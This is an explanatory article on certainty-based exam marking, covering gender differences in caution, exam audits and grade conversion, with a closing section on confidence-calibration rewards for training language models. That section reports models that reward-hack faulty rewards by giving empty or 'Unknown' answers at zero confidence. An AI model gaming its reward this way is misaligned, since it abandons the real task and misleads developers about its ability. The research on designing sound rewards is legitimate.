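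In the 80-token version, participants were paid by a quadratic rule. They earned $2 per puzzle for putting every token on the right piece and nothing for putting them all on a wrong one. Putting ten tokens on each piece guaranteed $1.13. Someone undecided between two pieces could put 40 tokens on each, which paid $1.50 if either was right and $0.50 otherwise. The screen showed these payments as participants moved the tokens.

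Paying for right answers raised the single-token group's accuracy 14.2 percentage points above the baseline. Harrison and colleagues found that letting people spread their tokens raised earnings by another 7.5 percentage points of the maximum (p = 0.026). Most of that gain came from the last dozen or so puzzles, where people rarely knew the answer.

Women did worse than men in the baseline group. With a single token, paying for accuracy seemed to help them, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With 80 tokens, women earned a larger share of the possible earnings than men, after adjustment for age, race, subject of study, religion and employment. The result held when the puzzles came in scrambled order, so women were not just using the rising difficulty as a clue. Black participants also did better once they could express their confidence.

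Harrison and colleagues conclude that women are more intelligent than men when the test measures intelligence properly. This conclusion depends on their view that knowing when you are unsure is part of intelligence. It also depends on the payments, which penalise overclaiming far more than too much caution. Suppose someone's favourite piece in a hard puzzle has a 25% chance of being right and the other seven share the remaining chance equally. An honest spread of tokens earns $1.14 on average. An even spread earns $1.13, about a cent less, while putting everything on the favourite earns $0.50, which is 64 cents less.

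Women may have judged their own knowledge better, or men may have overclaimed on hard puzzles, and total earnings cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same people might also rank differently under a scheme that penalised caution more. The groups were fairly small and came from one university, and the researchers say they do not seek to generalise beyond that population.

Harrison and colleagues ran a second experiment to test the common claim that women avoid competition. Participants had ten minutes to solve up to 12 scrambled puzzles. The top payment per puzzle was $2 under an ordinary rate and $8 in a tournament, and participants could choose between the two. In this experiment, 43 people had one token per puzzle and 45 had 80. The researchers conclude that women did not lack the confidence to compete and chose as any risk-averse person should. A woman who judges her ability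 accurately may still turn down a tournament because she dislikes the risk.

### Dislike of risk or doubt about ability

The remedy for a group's caution depends on its cause. Feedback can help students who know more than they think, but it won't necessarily help those who judge themselves accurately and fear losing marks.

In the Madrid contest, Iriberri and Rey-Biel gave students a questionnaire right after the test in two of the three years. Girls were less likely than boys to agree that they were good at maths. Controlling for this, and for how far students overestimated their number of right answers, barely changed the gap in blanks. Controlling for their measure of risk attitude shrank the extra gap until it was no longer significant, and they concluded that risk aversion was the main cause.

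The question Iriberri and Rey-Biel used to measure willingness to take risks was too close to asking how many blanks students had left. It asked when they had chosen to answer on the part of the test where a blank earned a point, with choices from only when "absolutely sure" to "always". The responses would therefore predict the number of blanks whatever the cause. Students with little faith in their own maths would also be "absolutely sure" less often, as Iriberri and Rey-Biel acknowledge. A separate measure, like the coin tosses that the German economics students faced three months before their exam, would have been more convincing.

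A study of Norwegian students who could ask for a second opinion on their grades points the other way. Hirshman and Willén (2024), in *Does Increasing the Riskiness of Choices Widen Gender Gaps?*, followed 12,684 students at the Norwegian School of Economics from 2009 to 2019. Until 2014, the second examiner knew the original grade and usually left it alone. A national reform then hid that grade from the second examiner, which made a request both more promising and riskier:

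| | Before the reform | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that raised the grade | 14.7% | 32.2% |
| Requests that lowered the grade | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Average gain per request, in grade points | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Men's requests, as a share of their assignments | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Women's requests, as a share of their assignments | 4.1% | 6.3% |

Hirshman and Willén report that the gender gap grew by 90%. In the table's simple averages, it grew from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, or about 70%. For written exams alone, it grew from 1.5 to 2.8 points, which is close to their figure. Women gained about as much per request as men, so they were no worse at choosing which grades to challenge, but they gained less overall because they asked less often.

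The original grades help to test the explanations. An F could not go any lower, and men and women with an F showed no significant difference in requests before or after the reform. This suggests that the possibility of a lower grade was part of what held women back from asking. But if women simply dreaded losses more, the gap should have grown most among students with an E, who risked failing the course. Instead, it grew mainly among students with a C, with weaker signs of growth at D. It did not grow significantly among students with a B, who on average stood to lose by asking.

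The researchers also estimated how risk-averse students would have to be to explain their choices. Before the reform, the estimates looked ordinary, with women somewhat more risk-averse than men. After the reform, both sexes would have had to enjoy risk, but a change in examining rules is unlikely to have altered their attitudes to risk that much. In a separate online experiment that measured risk attitudes and beliefs, beliefs and confidence predicted who wanted a regrade better than risk attitudes did.

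Hirshman and Willén conclude that differences in attitudes to risk and loss cannot explain the wider gap without differences in belief. The calculation of risk aversion assumes that students knew the real odds after the reform, which many probably didn't. A regrade also depends on another examiner's judgment, so confidence in winning one is not quite the same as confidence in an exam answer.

In the exam Atwater and Saygin studied, the social science section counted for less in maths and science students' total scores, so these students had little to lose there. Yet the gap between men and women in the share of questions left blank was 5.9 percentage points, about as large as in the easier maths section. Atwater and Saygin take this as a sign that risk aversion is not the only cause. It is weaker evidence against loss aversion, because a student who dreads each lost mark can be just as cautious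 when the marks count for less.

Attitudes to losing marks are a weaker explanation for the results in the literature section. Women and men did not differ significantly in leaving questions blank there, and men left more blank once the researchers allowed for blanks in other sections. Students' beliefs about their own ability also varied by subject. Among students with the same number of right answers, women were 8.6 percentage points less likely than men to say they were good at maths, and 12.4 points more likely to say they were good at literature. Allowing for these self-assessments reduced the gap in the harder maths section from 9.1 to 7.3 points.

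Belief in one's own ability therefore seems to explain part of the gap, and it varies by subject. Much of the gap remains unexplained, and none of these studies rules out a greater dislike of losing marks as another cause. Under certainty-based marking, either cause would make a group choose lower certainty levels than its knowledge justifies, so an examiner can detect the problem before knowing the reason.

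### Auditing an exam

An audit should begin with the marking scheme. If a certainty level never gives the highest expected mark, students who honestly choose it lose marks on average, and whichever group chooses it more often will lose more. If every level gives the highest expected mark for some range of confidence, the examiner can compare how often men and women were right at each level, then calculate how many marks each group lost through its choice of levels.

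Suppose a class's men and women have each given 10,000 answers under the UCL marks, and each group got 8,000 right:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men: number of answers | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | |
| Men: share right | 60% | 75% | 94% | 16,100 |
| Women: number of answers | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | |
| Women: share right | 60% | 84.5% | 94% | 14,700 |

The women used level 3 less often, which could simply mean that they were sure of fewer answers. But their accuracy at level 2 was 84.5%, above the 80% threshold for level 3, so many of those answers belonged at level 3. The men's and women's results at level 3 look the same, so comparing only those would not have revealed this.

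To find how many marks were lost by choosing the wrong certainty level, the examiner re-marks each batch of answers at the level that earns the most marks for its share of right answers. The women's level 2 answers earned 5,520 marks and would have earned 6,420 at level 3, so they lost at least 900 marks. The men's batches were all at the right level already.

The real loss may be larger. In this example, the women's level 2 batch contains 2,000 answers with a 75% chance of being right, which belonged there, and 2,000 with a 94% chance, which should have been at level 3. Moving only the second set would have gained 1,400 marks. The examiner can't tell the two sets apart, but can compare the total marks of men and women who got the same number of answers right. Here that gap is also 1,400 marks, or 0.14 per answer. In a real class, part of such a gap could come from a difference in discrimination,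 meaning that one group is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The comparison within levels can also mislead if one group knows more, since that group will be right more often at level 3 even if both groups start using it at the same degree of confidence. Comparing students with similar numbers of right answers reduces this problem. The UCL researchers made the within-level comparison on an unusually large number of answers per student and found no significant difference between men and women at any level. A single class test will be much less conclusive. With 2,000 level 2 answers from each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of nearly 3 percentage points in accuracy.

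The margin is wider still if a few students behave very differently from the rest, because each student's answers tend to be alike. The examiner can allow for this by shuffling the labels "man" and "woman" among the students at random, keeping all of a student's answers under the same label, then recalculating the gap and repeating this a thousand times. If the shuffled gaps are often as large as the real one, the examiner has little evidence of a difference.

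The examiner should repeat the audit for each subject or topic, since the Turkish gap was largest in maths and did not appear in literature. The examiner should also check stronger students separately, because a gap that is small on average could still decide who gets a prize or a place on a competitive course. The same method works for other groups, such as students taking the exam in a second language.

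A negative-marking exam needs an extra step, because blanks contain no answers to check. The examiner could ask students to write down their best guess for each question they leave blank and tell them it won't count. If women's uncounted guesses are right 40% of the time on five-option questions with a quarter-mark penalty, they lose an average of 0.25 marks for each blank. Some students won't guess carefully when the guess doesn't count, so the true loss may be larger.

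If the audit finds a real loss, the examiner can look for the cause by making confidence reports count toward the mark on only some questions. A group that is cautious only on those questions probably fears the penalty, but if it is equally cautious throughout, it more likely underestimates what it knows and should benefit more from seeing how often its level 2 answers were right.

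## Turning confidence marks into grades

*Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) reports that students who get 80% of their answers right typically earn only half of the marks available under the UCL scheme. An examiner can convert these totals into more familiar grades, but the effort makes sense only if the totals measure knowledge better than the number of right answers does. Most of the evidence that they do comes from UCL's medical exams.

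### Less luck in the total

An exam is reliable if students would get much the same marks on another set of similar questions. It is valid if the marks measure what the examiner wants to know, which here is how well students know the subject. Examiners rarely set the same class two equivalent exams, so they usually estimate reliability from a single paper with a figure called Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = *k*/(*k* - 1) × (1 - *S*/*T*)

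Here *k* is the number of questions, *S* is the sum of the variances of the marks on each question, and *T* is the variance of the students' total marks. Variance measures how widely marks are spread. If students' marks on each question were unrelated to their marks on the others, *T* would equal *S* and alpha would be 0. When the same students do well throughout, the totals are much more spread out and alpha approaches 1.

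Gardner-Medwin calculated alpha for six UCL exams, each with about 350 students and 250 to 300 true-false questions. Alpha was 0.873 for the percentage of right answers and 0.925 for the confidence marks on the same papers (p < 0.001). An alpha of 0.873 means that consistent differences between students account for about 87% of the variance in their totals, and chance accounts for the other 13%. The variance from chance was therefore 14.6% as large as the variance from consistent differences, compared with 8.1% for confidence marks.

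The improvement comes largely from giving lucky guesses less weight. Suppose a student knows 150 answers for certain and guesses the other 100. The student could easily guess anywhere from 40 to 60 of them right, a difference of 20 marks. If the examiner counts right answers, learning an answer raises its average mark only from 0.5 to 1, so 20 marks of luck are worth as much as knowing 40 more answers. Under the UCL marks, learning an answer raises its average from 0.5 to 3, so the same 20 marks are worth only eight more answers. The gain in a real exam is much smaller because students are partly sure of many answers and sometimes lose 6 marks on a confident mistake. It may be smaller still on questions with five options, where blind guesses succeed less often.

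In the later analysis of 17 exams, Gardner-Medwin found a smaller improvement in alpha, from 0.887 to 0.924. This reduces the typical effect of chance on a student's result from about 4.3 percentage points to 3.5, on a scale where blind guessing scores 0% and a perfect paper scores 100%.

Alpha also depends on who takes the exam. Hendriks and colleagues report that an exam without confidence marks had an alpha of 0.77 for one half of a Dutch class and 0.87 for the other. That difference is about twice the UCL improvement. The UCL comparison avoids this problem because both scores came from the same students' answers.

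### Knowledge or personal style?

A score can be consistent without measuring knowledge. If an examiner added a bonus for height to every answer, tall students would do better on every part of the exam and alpha would rise. Confidence marks could have a similar effect. Dan, the student who counts losses double, loses marks through caution on every part of the exam, and the consistent gap between him and a bolder classmate with the same knowledge can raise alpha.

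Gardner-Medwin and Gahan tested this objection by splitting each exam into odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. If confidence marks mainly reflected personal style, marks on one half should predict confidence marks on the other half, but they should be no better than a count of right answers at predicting how many answers are right there. Gardner-Medwin repeated the test on the 17 exams and gives the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

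| Score on one half | Score predicted on the other half | Whole class | Bottom third of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number right | Number right | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Confidence marks | Confidence marks | 0.859 | 0.560 |
| Confidence marks | Number right | 0.829 | 0.460 |

Confidence marks on one half of an exam were better than the number of correct answers on that half at predicting the number of correct answers on the other half. The advantage was small but consistent across the exams. Gardner-Medwin concludes in lecture slides that this "can only be" because confidence marks measure knowledge more efficiently.

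That conclusion is mostly right, and the table allows a rough estimate of how far. If both kinds of score reflected the same differences between students, apart from luck, the correlation in the last row should be the square root of 0.814 × 0.859, or 0.836. The actual figure is 0.829, so the two scores measure nearly the same thing. The same reasoning suggests that about two-thirds of the gain in reliability comes from measuring students' knowledge more precisely. The other third reflects something else that is consistent about them, which could be skill in judging their own answers or a habit like Dan's. In the bottom third of the class, where passes and fails are decided, the split is closer to even, although selecting students by score makes these correlations harder to interpret.

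Two features of the analysis may make confidence marks look better than they are. Gardner-Medwin first re-marked each student's answers at the certainty levels that suited their accuracy, which removes much of the effect of habitual caution or boldness. Unadjusted marks may depend more on these habits. The questions in at least six of the exams also came in groups of five on related topics, so an odd-even split puts questions from the same group into both halves. A student who happened to revise one topic would do well in both halves, especially under confidence marking. Keeping each topic within one half would be a stricter test.

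Even a perfect result on the split-exam test would not show that the marks are fair to every student, because confidence marks can rank a class more accurately overall while giving Dan too few marks on both halves of the exam.

### Mixed results outside UCL

Gardner-Medwin cites Ahlgren's 1969 review, *Reliability, predictive validity, and personality bias of confidence-weighted scores*, as evidence that other forms of confidence marking had already produced more reliable scores. But Curran (2012), in *Building a Better Test with Confidence (Testing)*, writes that across the field the benefits varied from study to study without a good explanation, and that researchers split into groups that each promoted their own scoring rules.

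Curran used computer simulations to look for an explanation. Confidence reports helped most on tests that were short, hard, or poor at separating strong students from weak ones. The benefit on hard tests makes sense, since students have little doubt to report on easy questions. These differences could explain why researchers who used different tests reached different conclusions, but Curran could not check because most of the old studies included too little detail about their questions.

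A scheme can make scores more reliable without rewarding honesty. In one version that Curran tried, students spread five points over five options and earned a mark in proportion to the points they put on the right one. A student who is 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of another averages 0.52 marks for an honest split of three points and two, but 0.6 for putting all five on the likelier option. If students split their points honestly anyway, the scores may become more reliable while those students earn lower marks than they could have.

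### From a total to a grade

Raw totals confuse students because they look low beside ordinary percentages. In his analysis of the 17 exams, Gardner-Medwin therefore rescaled the average mark so that a student who guesses every answer at level 1, averaging 0.5, gets 0%, and one who averages the maximum of 3 gets 100%. He then raised the resulting fraction to the power 0.6, which lifts the middle of the scale. For example, an average of 1.5 marks is 40% of the way from 0.5 to 3, and 0.4 to the power 0.6 is 0.58, or 58%. If that student got 80% of the answers right, the ordinary score on the same scale, where guessing gets 0%, would be 60%. Across the 17 exams, converted confidence marks averaged 55.0%, and scores based on the number right averaged 53.3%.

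The 2013 method is easier to explain. The examiner starts with the percentage of right answers, then adds a bonus, which can be negative, based on the gap between the student's average mark and the average they would have got by using the single best confidence level for every answer. With 80% right, that average would be 1.2. A student who averaged 1.5 did better by 0.3. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so the final score is 83%.

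Anna and Ben, the two students who each got 70 out of 100 true-false questions right, show how the methods differ:

| | UCL total out of 300 | Raw percentage | Stretched scale | Accuracy plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who used level 2 throughout | 80 | 27% | 28% | 70% |
| Ben, who separated solid answers from guesses | 130 | 43% | 50% | 75% |
| Ben, if overconfident about his guesses | 105 | 35% | 40% | 72.5% |

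On the stretched scale, 70 right answers would earn 40% under ordinary marking, so Anna loses 12 points for failing to tell her right answers from her wrong ones, while under the bonus method she loses nothing.

Gardner-Medwin chose the factor of 0.1 because it made scores on odd and even questions agree best. The correlation between students' rankings on the two halves rose from 0.80 for accuracy alone to 0.86 with the bonus, nearly as high as the 0.87 for full confidence marks. He equates this gain with adding 57% more ordinary questions. The power to predict accuracy on the other half rose by only 16%, but that probably understates the benefit, because accuracy depends partly on luck, which no score can predict.

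Confidence reports also take time that students could spend on more questions. The Tehran exams allowed 15 extra seconds per question. If an ordinary question takes a minute, an exam without confidence reports could fit 25% more questions, which would cancel a good part of the gain.

The bonus preserves the incentive to report confidence honestly, because the average it uses for comparison depends only on how many answers are right. A student's choice of levels therefore affects the grade only through the usual marks, and the thresholds stay at 67% and 80%. But a much larger factor would break the best-effort condition. For a student with more than 80% right, one more right answer at level 1 adds one mark to the total but raises the total needed for a bonus by nine. With a factor of 0.1, the bonus falls by the equivalent of 0.8 of a right answer, so the student still gains overall. With a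 factor of 0.15, it would fall by 1.2, and the student would get a higher grade by answering wrong on purpose.

A simpler bonus can fail in another way, by rewarding exaggeration. In *Formative Assessment of Diagnostic Testing in Family Medicine with Comprehensive MCQ*, students stated their certainty as a percentage and could earn up to two bonus points. One point depended on their average certainty in right answers, and the other on how low their average certainty was in wrong ones. On a long test, a student who expects to get 70% right does best by claiming 100% certainty in every answer that is more than 70% likely to be right and 0% in all the others.

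#### Changes in rank and pass marks

Smrkolj and colleagues used the accuracy-plus-bonus method in their Ljubljana revision test. The average was 79.8% for accuracy and 80.4% with the bonus, not a significant difference (p = 0.41). They compared the two sets of scores as if each came from different students, which makes a small change harder to detect. But the method should produce similar averages, since positive and negative bonuses largely cancelled out.

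Many students changed places in the ranking. On a 20-question test, one lucky answer is worth 5 percentage points, so some reordering could correct for luck, but it could equally come from chance in the bonuses. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no second test to compare with the first. Although the study has "reliability" in its title, it did not measure reliability in the sense of alpha. It found no link between scores and learning style ("visual", "auditory" and so on), a classification that the researchers describe as disputed.

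The students' most common worry was that someone with fewer right answers could get a better grade. An examiner who adopts the scheme has to defend that outcome. This may be easier with a visible bonus of a few points than with a converted total, because students can see how many points came from right answers and how many came from judging how likely those answers were to be right.

The pass mark affects how students near it report their confidence. Examiners also need to reconsider its level, because bonuses, typically 2 to 5 percentage points in the UCL exams, would let more students pass if it stayed the same.

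The examiner could apply the re-marking from the 17-exam analysis, which raised scores by 1.2% on average, to students who judge their certainty badly. Gardner-Medwin calls this "perhaps generous" but points out that no student could then blame a fail on poor calibration. However, overclaiming would carry much less risk if students knew about the re-marking in advance. Someone who marked every answer at level 3 and got 70% right would have those answers re-marked at level 2.

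### Effects on learning

The evidence that the scheme improves how students study is weaker than the evidence on exam scores. Students often say that it helps. In an early UCL evaluation, 67% rated it useful or very useful, as did 94% of the 49 students who completed the questionnaires in Ljubljana. But Smrkolj and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Schoendorfer and Emmett in which about 60% of medical students saw benefits and 30% thought it a waste of time.

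Hendriks and colleagues ran one of the few controlled trials, with 389 first-year students in Nijmegen. The four-week cell biology course had 13 computer-based practice modules. One group used the UCL marks in a module on chromatin, and the other used them the next day in a module on DNA replication, so each group served as the comparison for the other. The researchers expected that losing 6 marks would lead students to ask instructors more questions. Students asked for help no more often, but the typical conversation lasted 110 seconds instead of 90.

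Exam scores on the two topics did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, since each student used the marks in only one module and the final exam had five questions on chromatin and six on replication. Students also usually worked in pairs, and discussing an answer with a partner may have prompted much the same reflection as reporting confidence in it.

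The evidence that students liked the course more is also weaker than it sounds. It comes from a survey that 159 students answered after trying the method, and there was no survey of students who hadn't tried it. Of the respondents, 43% wanted the method in future modules and 33% did not. Only 23% expected it to improve their exam results.

Asking students how confident they are may do little unless they act on what they learn. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues cite research in which students' results in science courses improved when they explicitly monitored and managed their own understanding, but not when they only monitored it unprompted. In Nijmegen, only 26 of the 159 students saved or printed their results for each question. A better trial would use the method throughout a course and require students to review their confident mistakes.

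### Why few institutions adopted it

Gardner-Medwin finds the low uptake puzzling because students accept the method readily. At UCL, students did more than staff to spread it to new medical science courses. He blames the low uptake on misconceptions among teachers. Some fear that the marks favour confident personalities or one sex, but UCL's data showed no gender gap, and the relationship between confidence marks and accuracy was almost identical across ethnic groups. Others assume that the method aims to boost students' self-confidence, but a student who discovers how much they were guessing may rightly become less confident.

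Some teachers object that an exam should reward right answers, regardless of how sure the student is. Gardner-Medwin replies that a lucky guess isn't knowledge and that a firm misconception is worse than admitted ignorance. His argument is strong for a medical exam, because a doctor who is wrongly certain may not check before treating a patient, but it applies less clearly to a history quiz. Even a teacher who cares only about right answers has some reason to use confidence marks, since they predicted right answers slightly better than marks that ignore confidence.

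Practical problems probably matter as much as principles. Hendriks and colleagues needed custom software and a laborious script to convert just two modules. Grades can easily go wrong even with ready-made software, as Moodle's guide shows. Moodle adds up the raw marks, so a student can score up to 300%. Unless an administrator turns on "Unlimited Grades", the gradebook may show 100% for anyone who averages more than one mark per question. Recent versions also need a plug-in before staff can see the confidence results. Questions need more careful wording too, because a student can lose 6 marks for an answer that was arguably right.

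These explanations come mainly from people who wanted the method to spread, and none of them surveyed the teachers who turned it down. Those teachers may have had good reasons. They would have had to rewrite questions, train students and answer complaints about grades, and they could have gained the same accuracy by making the exam longer. Asking for confidence without grading it avoids most of that work. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues describe professional certification courses in which software compares learners' confidence with their results to decide which questions to show them again.

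## Writing the scheme as a reward for a trained model

The UCL table has one column of marks for right answers and one for wrong answers, and a confidence reward for an AI model also needs separate values for right and wrong answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write these values as functions of the stated confidence *c*, with *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one.

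Training repeats the same few steps many thousands of times. The model reads a question, reasons in text, and writes an answer followed by a number such as 0.7. A program compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward of *f*(0.7) or *g*(0.7), depending on whether they match. The model makes many attempts at each question, and training reinforces the ones that received a higher reward than average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used 32 attempts per question in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. If the model tends to write 0.95 beside unreliable answers, those attempts receive lower rewards on average, and the model should gradually do this less.

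Grading errors affect the confidence reports as well as the scores, because the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. If a grader rejects one right answer in ten, perhaps because the wording differs from the reference, a model that is certain of its answer does best by reporting 90% confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers, partly because grading errors could make training unstable.

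### Correctness plus a quadratic penalty

Damani and colleagues pay 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, then subtract the squared error of the confidence report. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* - (*c* - *y*)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 - (1 - *c*)² and a wrong one earns -*c*². This is the quadratic rule with an extra mark for every right answer. The same addition stopped the teacher's version from rewarding deliberate mistakes.

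If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *c*, the expected reward is *p*² - (*c* - *p*)². The second part is the loss from misreporting, which is zero only when *c* equals *p*. The first part grows with *p*, so under honest reporting, an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 50% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. If it finds an answer with an 80% chance of being right and reports 80%, it averages 0.64.

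Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for their main experiments. They trained one version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and another on maths problems. They removed one or both of the required paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Test | Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
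|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness plus quadratic penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other subjects, after HotpotQA training | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness plus quadratic penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, after maths training | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
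| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness plus quadratic penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points. The last column gives the chance that a right answer was given higher confidence than a wrong one. Confidence reports that carry no information would score 0.5.

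The comparison slightly disadvantages the model trained only on correctness, because its training did not include stating confidence. The researchers got its confidence ratings by adding a prompt after the answer. Most of the improvement still came from the reward. When the researchers also prompted the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The model trained with the quadratic penalty had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis.

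In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this for unfamiliar subjects, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA and maths the error fell, mainly because the model got more answers right while remaining very confident. The article also says that the new method gives up no accuracy, which is nearly true. The method lost 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA, and the maths-trained version lost 1.6 points on other subjects.

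A poorly calibrated model can look well calibrated on a single test. On a set of common-sense questions, every version got about 90% right. The model trained only on correctness claimed 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so its confidence matched its accuracy by coincidence, as it would for a strong student who ticks level 3 on every line.

Damani and colleagues also found gains on two other models. The HotpotQA calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. A separate model trained to judge the answers was competitive with their method on maths, where its discrimination was 0.78. But it did worse on unfamiliar subjects, and it requires a developer to train and run a second large model.

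### When a wrong answer pays best

A reward for calibration alone, -(*c* - *y*)², has the same flaw as the teacher's original quadratic rule. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward, while an honest model with a 60% chance of being right averages -0.24.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on this reward, starting from the model that already got 63% of HotpotQA questions right. After training, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. When they let the reward adjust only the analysis and the confidence report, not the answer, accuracy held at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. But discrimination was only 0.53, so the reported confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

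An extra mark for right answers does not always solve the problem. With this bonus, the logarithmic rule gives 1 + ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 - *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. An honest model averages less than zero whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%, so it would earn more by giving nonsense at almost zero confidence, which scores about zero. Damani and colleagues showed this effect in a guessing game with five options, where the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next. Under the logarithmic reward it gave an invalid answer nearly every time and its accuracy was 0, while under the quadratic reward it got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, though, the model trained with the logarithmic reward still got 59.5% right and showed no sign of deliberate errors, so it remained unclear how much the problem matters on realistic questions.

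### Three conditions for a sound reward

Tan and colleagues call a reward "non-hackable" if it is proper, satisfies the best-effort condition, and is interpretable. A reward is interpretable if higher stated confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.

They also define a weak form of the requirement, which lets a false report of confidence earn as much as an honest one, but not more. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one meets only the weak form, because it ignores the stated confidence.

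The best-effort condition is easy to check once a reward is proper. Tan and colleagues prove that the honest model's expected reward rises at a rate of *f*(*c*) - *g*(*c*), the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence, so this gap must never be negative. It is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer only needs to check it there. The Damani reward gives 0 for both right and wrong answers at that point, so it only just passes. If the developer doubles the quadratic penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns -1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails.

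Under the doubled penalty, an honest model with probability *p* of being right earns *p*(2*p* - 1) on average. It earns 0.12 on a question it has a 60% chance of getting right, and -0.08 on one with a 40% chance. A nonsense answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by trying the first question and giving up on the second. The expected reward also falls as *p* rises from 0 to 25%, so a model just beginning to learn a difficult kind of question would earn less as it first improved.

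#### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion) and Gemma 4 E2B. They trained Qwen 2.5 on all four datasets: HotpotQA, a modified HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, and the maths problem collections BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They trained Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma only on the modified HotpotQA.

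The table gives the share of right answers from Qwen 2.5 after training with some of these rewards:

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Quadratic or logarithmic rule alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic rule | 20% | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| Correctness plus doubled quadratic penalty | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
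| Correctness plus quadratic penalty (Damani) | 63% | 20% | 40% | 31% |

The two faulty rewards in the middle of the table did the most damage, proportionally, on hard questions. On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty removed about a sixth of the right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which suggests that the model was giving up rather than simply getting worse. The larger loss on hard questions doesn't show this by itself, because a model that had simply become worse might also lose more on them.

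Under the doubled penalty, the model earns more reward by answering "Unknown" even on questions it would get right almost half the time, though some developers might welcome that answer as an honest admission. A developer who wants the model to decline some questions can choose a confidence threshold and set the reward for "Unknown" so that declining scores higher only below that threshold.

The damage varied greatly between datasets. On ordinary HotpotQA, accuracy was 64.7% with the logarithmic reward and 65.7% with correctness only, which fits the earlier experiment where nothing seemed to go wrong. On DeepMath, the same reward left almost no correct answers. Testing a reward on one dataset therefore can't show that it is safe. Overall accuracy may even rise during training while the model stops trying to solve the hardest problems, so it is better to compare results at each level of difficulty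 with those from a model trained only on correctness.

The logarithmic rule can still work with two changes. Tan and colleagues scaled it down to about a fifth of its size and kept reported confidence at least about half a percentage point away from 0% and 100%. Within that range the reward meets the best-effort condition, and accuracy on the hard questions of the modified HotpotQA returned to 21%.

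Meeting all three conditions did not always preserve accuracy. A model trained with the Brier-log hybrid, which meets them, answered only 33% of easy DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The conditions describe which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may still fail to produce that behaviour.

### Checking the UCL marks

The proofs assume that the reward changes smoothly with confidence, so the three-level UCL table needs a direct check. The table meets the interpretability condition because marks for right answers rise with each confidence level and marks for wrong answers fall.

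The table is also proper for a model that chooses among the three levels. If the model reported a percentage and a program converted it to a level, the table would be only weakly proper, because every report above 80% would earn the same reward.

The table also meets the best-effort condition, because a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every level. An honest model's expected mark rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to 0.67 at the first threshold, 1.2 at the second and 3 at certainty, while deliberate nonsense earns at most 0.

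A developer could therefore use these marks as a training reward without encouraging deliberate errors, though the model would learn to report only three levels of confidence.

### Adding up side bets

The UCL marks contain only two side bets. A reward for a full percentage report needs many more, spread over the whole range.

Wu, Liu and colleagues began by setting a random confidence threshold for each question in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first released in December 2025). They stated the threshold in the prompt and rewarded the model for answering only when its confidence was higher, a goal they call behavioural calibration. The training failed. The model declined about as often at every threshold, and it declined some questions even when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

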